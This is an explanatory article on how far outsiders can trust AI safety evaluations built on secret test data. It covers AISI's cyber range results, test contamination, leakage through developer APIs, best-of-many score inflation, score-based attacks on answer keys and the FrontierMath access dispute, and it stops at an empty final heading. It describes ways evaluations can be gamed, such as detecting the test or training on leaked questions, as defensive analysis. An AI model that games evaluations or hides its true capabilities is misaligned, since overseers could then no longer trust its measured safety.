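# Trusting AI safety evaluations whose test data stays secret

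## What does a score on a secret test ask outsiders to believe?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards work. Governments, AI companies and independent groups run these evaluations, and regulators, customers and security teams rely on the results. Many evaluators keep the contents of their tests secret, partly because a model can memorize a published test and partly because some test material is dangerous to publish. Everyone else sees only a score and a description of the test, and must decide how much to believe.

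One example is Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. A cyber range is a simulated computer network, which here a model has to break into without human help. AISI published results on 1 December 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it completed, after an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the five hours in the headline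 refers to its quickest run.

AISI reported the result with caveats. It had tested the models without their cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security staff to monitor it and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

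Readers can check some of this without running the test. If the runs were independent, a model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed in all twelve only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78 per cent. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the company's top tier, in its own documentation, which agrees with AISI's finding. Repeating the test is harder, because OpenAI reserves the version that refuses less for a small group of approved security users, and AISI has reason to guard the details of the network, on which it plans to run other companies' models. Outsiders therefore depend on AISI's account of what happened in the 23 successful runs.

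People are already acting on that account. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculus for all organisations. Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

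### The parts of a test

Most tests are simpler than a simulated network. They usually consist of a test set, a list of questions or tasks with a reference answer for each. The model's output is compared with the reference answers, and the marks are added up. A short program can do this for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions need a rubric, a written list of what a right answer must contain. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that experts write the institute's rubrics, a language model uses them to grade the answers, and staff calibrate that grader against human experts' scores. The questions, together with the answers or scoring rules, are the test's reference data. In Zero Energy, the network takes the place of the question. It has no reference answer in the usual sense, because AISI planted no route in, and the model is judged on whether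 it got through.

The developer is the company or group that built the model. The evaluator is whoever runs the test and reports the result, which is sometimes the developer.

Contamination happens when test material is used to train or tune a model, so that the model's score overstates its ability. This makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a hacking test. The mistake is worse on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because contamination then makes the model look safer than it is. To guard against this, evaluators keep a held-out set, a part of the test that they withhold from developers in general or from one named developer.

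### Why evaluators keep tests secret

Contamination is the more common reason to keep a test secret. Developers train on much of the public internet, so a published test tends to end up in training data even if nobody means to cheat. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

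A test kept off the internet can still reach the developer, though. Many leading models run only on their developers' machines, so an evaluator has to send each question there through an application programming interface (API). Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the evaluator must then take the developer's word that it is not logging the questions. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully held-out set.

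The other reason to keep test data secret is that it can be dangerous. A rubric for a question about growing a dangerous pathogen has to list the essential steps, which makes it a partial set of instructions. Tests of hacking ability raise the same problem. The evaluator wants to keep this material from the public, but the developer may legitimately need it to fix the model. If contamination is the only concern, the evaluator can publish the questions after retiring them, but instructions for growing a pathogen would still be dangerous then.

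Evaluators also differ in how much they hide. Some publish the questions and withhold only the answers, which suits topics where the questions are harmless but the answers could be dangerous. Outsiders can then judge whether the questions are fair and relevant, but a developer can write its own answers and train on those. Others keep the questions secret but publish the rule for success, such as taking over a particular machine in a hacking test. Outsiders then know what the model achieved but have trouble telling how hard it was. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluation services, hides both questions and answers for its SEAL leaderboards. But running a test even once through a developer's API sends all the questions to the developer's machines, so only the answers stay hidden from the developer.

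### Six claims inside one score

Anyone who takes a score at face value accepts six separate claims. Each can be false while the other five are true.

1. The evaluator fixed the test in advance. Suppose an evaluator reads the model's answers, decides that nine questions were badly worded, and drops them. It may do this openly and in good faith, but the model's answers have now shaped the test that produced its score.

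2. The developer had not seen the test. An evaluator tests one model through an API, the developer logs the questions, and they turn up in the training data for the next model. The evaluator did nothing wrong and may never find out.

3. The test is sound in content. An answer key can contain errors, or the questions can measure something other than what the label promises. Truong and colleagues imagine a test of "general intelligence" that mostly rewards writing code or recalling facts.

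4. The evaluator ran the test as described. The write-up gives the model no internet access, but someone left a connection open on the test machine and the model looked things up.

5. The report is complete. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models, and published only the strongest. Every one of those scores could have been accurate. Yet if all 27 versions had been equally good, the best of 27 noisy scores would still sit about two standard errors too high on average.

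6. The result applies to the model in use. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may gain by submitting one version for testing and selling another, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the most useful commercially. A routine update a week after the test can have the same effect with no such motive.

Most of these failures need no dishonesty, so an evaluator's good name settles less than one might hope.

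Zero Energy does fairly well on timing. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, so AISI had little chance to adjust it based on earlier attempts. The institute's early post also describes a kind of preregistration, in which staff write and approve the experiments, and even a draft report, before the model arrives. This helps AISI more than outsiders, who would need a copy published beforehand to compare with the final report.

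A developer is also unlikely to have seen a new network, and OpenAI could hardly have trained its models on a planted solution that did not yet exist. This protection will weaken with reuse, because any run on a developer's own servers gives that developer a chance to see the network.

The setup error weakens the test's soundness. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, so people outside the institute did examine it, though the NCSC belongs to the same government. But the network the models attacked differed slightly from the one AISI meant to build. The result is good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get the foothold. Outsiders can't work out how much the extra access helped. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

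The same error is also relevant to whether the runs went as described. Outsiders know about it because AISI told them, which is a reason to trust the rest of the account, but AISI can only disclose the mistakes it has noticed. AISI also reported the interrupted run and the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would still leave GPT-6 Astra with eleven out of twelve. Outsiders have to trust that AISI didn't discard any other runs.

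AISI itself warns against using its result to draw conclusions about the model in use. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. The result describes what the underlying model can do if those safeguards fail or someone removes them.

Readers also have to trust the evaluator more when a model fails a test than when it succeeds. Twelve break-ins show that the model could break in under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero break-ins show much less because, as AISI concedes, it might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompting. To conclude from a secret test that a model is safe, a reader has to believe the six claims and also that the evaluator tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

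### Content and design

An evaluator who hides the questions can still be open about much else. Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, into content and design. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure for combining marks on individual questions into one score. The design consists of the construct, meaning the ability or tendency the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the evidence that scores track it. They argue that the content should be private and the design public. One of their examples is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

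*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, similarly explains that the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself in a company network that has been through threat modelling and a security review. AISI also concedes that the range is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A security professional can argue with all of this without seeing the range itself.

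Of the six claims, publishing a test's design mainly supports soundness, and only partly. Readers can judge whether the evaluator chose the right thing to measure, but they cannot find wrong answers in a secret answer key. Publishing the design also does not make leaks, botched runs or missing results easier to detect.

It is also unclear whether scoring rules should be private or public. Truong and colleagues count the matching rule as content to keep private, yet elsewhere in the same paper they list scoring criteria among the things to publish. Bucknall and colleagues would sometimes hide methods and metrics as well as questions. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that detected the conditions of the US emissions test and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. They suggest that if the company had known the procedure in less detail, it could not have written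 software that detected the test so precisely. That is a fair argument for hiding the scoring rules from a developer, but outsiders who don't know how the evaluator marks an answer cannot tell what a score of 80 per cent means.

The available remedies fall into three groups. Controlled access lets vetted people examine the confidential material under supervision and release only checked results. Cryptography and sealed hardware can show, without revealing the data, that it hasn't changed or that a machine ran the stated program on it. Rules on independence govern who may hold the secret data, who pays them, and what they must disclose about their ties to the developer.

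## How well does secrecy protect a test, and for how long?

Hiding a test is worthwhile only if contamination distorts scores badly and secrecy prevents it. The best recent measurement of the distortion comes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch, mixing from 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training text. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

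Models trained on up to about ten copies of the test still failed almost every problem. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. That many copies made up about 2 per cent of the largest model's training text, which is a large share for one test. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to near zero, the same level as models that had never been trained on the test.

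A test can leak into a model some time before the model's score shows it. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave to the reference solutions. On this measure, a single copy of the test in the training data made almost every model do better than an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power, according to their fitted trend.

Some of the effect of contamination is easy to undo. Training for longer on fresh text reduced it, and so did raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

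These results don't give a correction factor for today's commercial models, which are far larger. A large model gains more from the same number of copies, but its training text is also much bigger, so each copy is a smaller share of it. The models in the experiment could hardly do any mathematics to begin with, so memory could not be confused with ability. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the thresholds may shift with scale. They also put the test, with solutions, into the main body of training text. A developer who has logged an evaluator's questions doesn't have the answers, but could write its own and train on both at the very end, where they would have more effect. The study is good evidence that contamination can produce a high score with no ability behind it, but much weaker evidence of how many points a leaked secret test would add to a frontier model's score.

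### Leaks through the developer's interface

An evaluator that tests a model through its developer's API depends on the developer not to train on the questions, unless the developer releases the model's weights and the evaluator can run everything on its own machines. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out that even a well-meaning developer may train on the questions, because they can be hard to pick out from ordinary traffic. Early practice was careless: in a survey they cite, 42 per cent of the papers reviewed may have passed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks, under terms that did not rule out training on it.

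Developers can benefit from this traffic even if no question is repeated. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, where users' prompts go to the developers whose models answer them. They fine-tuned a model on data mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompt, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Training on similar questions apparently helped a great deal, and an evaluator who keeps each question secret but uses the same format for years still lets developers learn what kind of question to train for.

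The usual defence is a zero-retention agreement, which is hard to verify but gives the evaluator a legal claim if a breach comes to light. It also depends on the developer's engineers knowing everywhere a prompt might end up, including error logs and backups, so even an honest company can breach it by mistake.

Some developers have reasons to keep prompts, such as looking for misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required all users to let it store prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, then declined to run its verified evaluations on the model. It offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Some testing evidently followed, because The Decoder later reported an ARC Prize figure of around 20 per cent for "Fable-class"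 models on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic partly relaxed the requirement in November 2026, so enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The questions still have to pass through Anthropic's systems to get an answer.

### ARC Prize's three levels of exposure

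ARC Prize assumes some leakage will happen and groups its tasks by how much exposure each set gets. In each task, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. Commercial models take the semi-private tasks through their developers' APIs. The private tasks are for a competition in which entrants submit their code and the organisers run it, so the questions don't have to be sent to an entrant's servers.

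The best-protected test set cannot be used on the models people most want to know about, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, unless both sides agree to run the test inside an enclave, a hardware-protected environment.

In its published testing policy, ARC Prize requires zero-retention agreements from every provider but concedes that semi-private tasks may still leak over time. Its other main defence is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also keeps web search off during tests, since a search could expose a task on the web. Donors, who include AI companies, get no privileged access to either hidden set. If someone manipulates a result, the foundation can remove it, announce the removal and ban the offender. Practice does not always match the policy, however. The policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*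 gives a cost of $26,000 for that model's score of 62.7 per cent.

The foundation also watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores catch up with public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap would also close if models became good at both.

Open-source entries must pass a stricter version of this check to get a verified score. On ARC-AGI-2, their public and semi-private scores must agree to within 3 percentage points. With 120 tasks and a true score of 50 per cent, the luck of which questions are on the test typically shifts a score by about 4.6 points (the standard error), so uncontaminated entries could easily fail. An entry contaminated with both sets would probably pass.

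### The best of 27 tries

A hidden test also becomes less reliable as developers see more of its scores, even if nobody ever sees a question. The simplest way this happens is that a developer tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score. On a test of 300 questions, a model whose true score is 50 per cent has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 2.9 points. A single attempt is as likely to come out too high as too low. But if the developer enters 27 equally good versions and reports only the best, the reported score will on average be about two standard errors too high, at almost 56 per cent.

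This assumes that the 27 errors are independent. They would not be, because all the versions answer the same questions and closely related versions tend to fail the same ones. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

| Versions entered | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
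| 5 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 27 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |

Most of the score inflation comes from the first few extra attempts. A longer test also reduces it, and 1,200 questions would halve every figure in the table. If the versions differ in ability, picking the top scorer selects partly for ability, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone how much of the lead is luck.

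Chatbot Arena let certain developers test models privately and publish only the version they preferred. Singh and colleagues sampled the site's contests between January and March 2025 and counted 27 private versions of Meta's Llama 4. They also traced ten private variants to Google, and another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They could not see the private variants' final scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained from this practice.

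The researchers entered their own models. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer free to choose would have published the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because it puts the gain from picking the best variant at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

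Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes with the companies the study criticises. LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the criticism. It told TechCrunch that it invited every developer to submit more models, and that the process was not unfair just because some developers chose to submit more than others. This addresses the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem, because the best score from many tries is too high even when every developer may make many tries.

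Chatbot Arena has no secret answer key, since users write the prompts and vote on the replies, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result on any test. For a secret safety test, outsiders need to know how many versions the developer entered and whether it could withdraw a result. Singh and colleagues recommend a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. The evaluator can also remove this bias by rescoring the winner on questions that were not used to choose it.

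### Learning the answers from the scores

A developer who sees the score after each attempt can use those scores to improve later submissions, even without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the 300 questions have yes-or-no answers, and the developer submits answer sheets filled in at random. About half will score slightly above 50 per cent. The developer keeps those, reverses every answer on the others, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet would score about 68 per cent on average with 100 random sheets, and about 93 per cent with 1,000.

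Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in 2015. A developer who submits a model has less control than someone who submits answers, but can unintentionally produce a weaker version of the same effect by keeping whichever changes raised the score. The risk is greatest when the test is small and developers receive scores often. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) discuss hidden test sets in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, as part of planning a contest in that field. They report that by 2024 ARC Prize had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that the organisers acknowledged the danger.

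Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what each score reveals. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The random sheets then reveal almost nothing, because few of them clear the margin. Blum and Hardt proved that, under this rule, the error in the best displayed score grows extremely slowly with the number of attempts. Their bound on this error is weak for small tests because it shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions. For 300 questions, it allows an error of tens of percentage points. The Ladder should do better than that in practice, but it removes only part of the luck in the best of 27.

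Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a related method, the reusable holdout, in the same year. It needs two sets of similar questions, one open to the developer and one hidden. The evaluator scores each entry on both. If the scores roughly agree, the evaluator returns only the open score, which tells the developer nothing new about the hidden set. If they disagree, the developer has probably overfitted to the open questions, and the evaluator returns the hidden score with some random noise added. The method allows a fixed number of these disagreements before the hidden set needs replacing. The hidden set can therefore be used for a very large number of entries as long as few of them overfit.

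Both methods suit contests with thousands of entries. A government institute that tests a few models a year can get most of the benefit by reporting fewer scores to the developer and rounding them more. The developer then learns less about what to fix, which matters if the test has found a dangerous fault.

### Limits, fresh questions and sealed exams

A cap on attempts is the simplest remedy, provided the evaluator knows who submitted each entry. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest in analysing dental scans, who counted only each team's latest entry. The organisers later found accounts with identical scores on many test cases, which independently trained models would be very unlikely to produce, and removed the duplicates. A safety evaluator deals with a few known companies, so a cap should be easier to enforce.

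ARC Prize changed its competition along these lines in 2025. It took the live leaderboard scores from the semi-private set and scored entries on the private set once, after the contest closed. Teams also had to publish their solutions before receiving their private scores. The top private score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03 per cent that year and reached 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Luck cannot explain a rise of that size. If all 1,455 teams in 2025 had been equally able, the luckiest would on average have scored about 15 points too high on 120 tasks. Some of the rise could still come from familiarity with the format. The 2025 winners, for instance, made heavy use of synthetic training puzzles, which secrecy does not prevent.

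Evaluators can also replace questions before they become too exposed. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose retiring a fixed share in every round. Researchers may then study the retired questions, but nobody may use them for new scores. Cioppa and colleagues suggest releasing questions in stages. Entrants first see a private question without its answer, and the question later joins the open training material. They note that the evaluator eventually runs out of private questions unless it keeps paying for new ones. New questions also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, because the new set may be easier or harder. Keeping some old questions in each set helps with the comparison, but those questions are the most exposed.

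A sealed exam does not need lasting secrecy. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an event modelled on school olympiads. The organisers collect tasks in confidence and publish only the rules in advance, such as time limits and permitted tools. Developers freeze their entries before they learn the tasks, or even what kinds of task there will be. The organisers then run every entry through the same software and afterwards release the tasks and the scoring code. If they discover a scoring bug during the event, they disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry. Task writers may not enter models in the same round, or at least must have no access to the sealed set.

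This approach addresses several leaks at once. Each developer gets one entry, so it can't pick the best of 27 scores or learn from an earlier one. Hiding the kinds of task also removes much of the advantage of a familiar format. In support of hiding them, Cruz and Aji cite a 2024 study in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent on new versions of well-known school mathematics problems. API logging matters less too, because the developer has already frozen its model by the time it sees a question, and the question will soon be public anyway.

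The weak point is freezing the model. If a developer offers only an API, the organisers have to trust its promise to keep the same version running, whereas a developer that submits weights cannot change them afterwards.

Safety evaluators could adopt most of this scheme, but the final release is a problem. An institute can write new questions about dangerous pathogens, use them once on a frozen model and retire them, but it can't then publish them for outsiders to check. Although single use protects the score from leaks, outsiders still have to trust the institute's judgment that the questions were good.

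Institutes cannot afford to use an expensive test only once. When AISI reuses the Zero Energy network, it would still be new to other companies' models, because a run on OpenAI's servers exposes it only to OpenAI. The next OpenAI model's score would deserve suspicion. To help readers judge this, an evaluator could publish with each result how many times that developer's systems had already handled the test and how many scores the developer had received.

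## What can go wrong inside a test that outsiders cannot read?

A developer can also get hold of a secret test by paying for it, as happened with FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. FrontierMath doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but it is one of the best-documented cases of problems with a secret test, mostly because Epoch later published the details.

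The problems are original, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns an answer, often a whole number, which Epoch's software compares with the answer key. Epoch published a few sample problems and kept the rest secret. In December 2024, OpenAI used the test to present a new model, o3, which scored about 25 per cent. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2 per cent.

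### OpenAI's access to the problems

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, which commissioned the test, paid for 300 problems, owns them, and has the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch may run any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else, so an outside auditor could not read the test without the consent of a company whose models the test ranks.

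Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the test in November and got permission only shortly before the o3 presentation. Epoch then made the partnership public but did not mention who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know either. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch concedes that it should have told them more systematically.

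The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Meyer (2025) reports in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material, and that Epoch could independently verify the models' abilities with a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen.

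Neither reassurance was worth much at the time. Outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement, and as Besiroglu described it, this one covered only training. Without training on the problems, a developer with the answers can still score every new version of its model and keep whichever changes help. Epoch's clarification said it was still finalising the held-out set, which was to have 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so only the solutions would be "unseen".

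OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself. Epoch AI later ran its own tests and got different results. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. All three explanations are innocent, but outsiders can't tell which is right.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 manipulative and asked OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but the company had not replied when the article appeared.

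Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has since published how many problems and solutions OpenAI has access to, which lets readers examine whether the access helped OpenAI.

### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

If OpenAI's models benefited from the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. The test has a larger, easier part called Tiers 1–3 and a research-level part called Tier 4. OpenAI has the questions for all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 but lacks the solutions to 53 of them. In Tier 4, Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 unpublished problems. Epoch also reported separate results for the two groups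 of Tier 4 problems for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and part of the test | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
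| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 per cent of the 53 held-out problems. The standard error of this 10-point gap is about 7.5 points, most of which comes from the small held-out group, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +25 points. The gap is not statistically significant, as Epoch says, but the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

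A held-out set of 53 problems could easily miss an advantage that mattered. If access added 10 points on the problems OpenAI could see in full, a comparison of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. It would detect a 15-point advantage about half the time and a 21-point advantage 80 per cent of the time. To detect a 10-point advantage 80 per cent of the time, Epoch would need almost 400 problems in each group, more than the whole test contains. Yet a 10-point advantage on 237 of the 290 problems would add 8 points to the overall score, which could easily put one company ahead of another.

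The gap is reversed in Tier 4, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 30 points higher on the problems OpenAI had not received. The same formula gives a standard error of about 14 points, which would make this gap barely statistically significant. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, luck alone would produce a gap at least this extreme about 7 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the figure is about 3 per cent.

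Epoch AI took the GPT-5.2 Pro result as showing no evidence of overfitting. That is fair, but the result doesn't show that access made no difference. Having the solutions is unlikely to make a model worse, so if the gap is more than luck, the held-out problems are probably easier for these models. That difference in difficulty could hide a real advantage from access. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro could solve 55 per cent of the held-out problems but, without access, only 10 per cent of the others. If access raised the second figure to 25 per cent, the results would match those Epoch reported.

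Other companies' models offer a better comparison. Epoch runs them on the same problems, and their developers have been given neither the held-out problems nor the rest. If Google's and Anthropic's models also did better on the held-out part of Tier 4, that part would be easier. If OpenAI's models did unusually well compared with those rivals on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, access probably helped.

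Even that would miss some kinds of help. OpenAI has the questions for all of Tiers 1–3 and could write its own solutions to the 53 held-out problems, which would raise scores in both groups. In Tier 4, Epoch's staff ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the held-out questions had already passed through OpenAI's systems before GPT-5.4 Pro took the test. OpenAI could also use the problems to decide which research ideas to pursue, and if that made its models better at mathematics generally, scores would rise in both groups.

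GPT-5.4 Pro almost certainly didn't memorise the solutions wholesale, because it would then have scored far above 52 per cent on the 237 problems and far above 25 per cent on the 28. Epoch's comparison doesn't rule out a smaller benefit to OpenAI's models.

### Errors in 42 per cent of the problems

The comparison also relied on a faulty test. On 11 May 2026, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, after a thorough human review, it released a second version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent in all. It has published 12 of the remaining 338.

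Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found that about 5 per cent needed correction. In a later analysis, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious. A random sample should give a fair estimate, so the second reviewers either missed most of the errors or applied a looser standard.

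The low error estimate affected how Epoch interpreted its results. In that later analysis, AI models had collectively solved 57 per cent of the problems. Epoch estimated that current models could solve at most 70 per cent, allowed 10 per cent for errors, and concluded that the remaining 20 per cent were probably too hard. But only 58 per cent of the original problems needed no correction. The models may already have solved most of the sound problems, and much of the apparent difficulty may have come from mistakes in the test. The two figures are probably close partly by coincidence, because a flawed problem can still have a usable answer key.

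Scores rose across the board in the second version, while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came top, with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. So the original test was still useful for comparing models, but it badly understated what they could do. That would be a serious failure in a safety test, because a wrong answer key makes a capable model look safer than it is, and the evaluator usually needs to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

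Outsiders have to trust Epoch's corrections, as they did its original answers. Its account of the errors is easy to believe, since an evaluator has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. Fable 5's score of 87 per cent is also some evidence that the new answer key is sound. A model that hasn't seen the answers will rarely match a wrong one, so the score suggests that no more than about 13 per cent of them are wrong. But AI helped with the review, which weakens this evidence. If the AI reviewers and Fable 5 tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree on a wrong answer.

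All the comparisons in the table predate these corrections. Errors could have created or hidden a gap if they were more common in one group. Tier 4 is especially vulnerable, because Epoch corrected or removed 19 of its 50 problems. If 14 of those were among the 28 that OpenAI had received, half of that group would have been faulty. Repeating the comparison on the second version would show whether the errors affected the result.

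The wrong answers in the old key could help detect memorisation. A model that works a problem out will almost never reach the same wrong answer as the key, but a model that has memorised the key will. Epoch could search its stored runs of OpenAI models for these answers. A few matches would be stronger evidence of memorisation than a gap of several points between two groups of problems.

Epoch AI had found some errors earlier, as models improved. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, it discovered faults in two Tier 4 problems. Its grading software had rejected correct answers to one, including an answer from the older GPT-5 Pro, and the question in the other was wrong. Staff also found a mistake in one of the public problems, where several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

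A problem can also be correct and still measure the wrong thing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Epoch AI reported this, but readers can't see the problems, so they can't judge how many other solutions used similar shortcuts. Epoch notes in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* that secrecy prevents it from giving many detailed examples of what a model got right or wrong.

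### What readers found in Humanity's Last Exam

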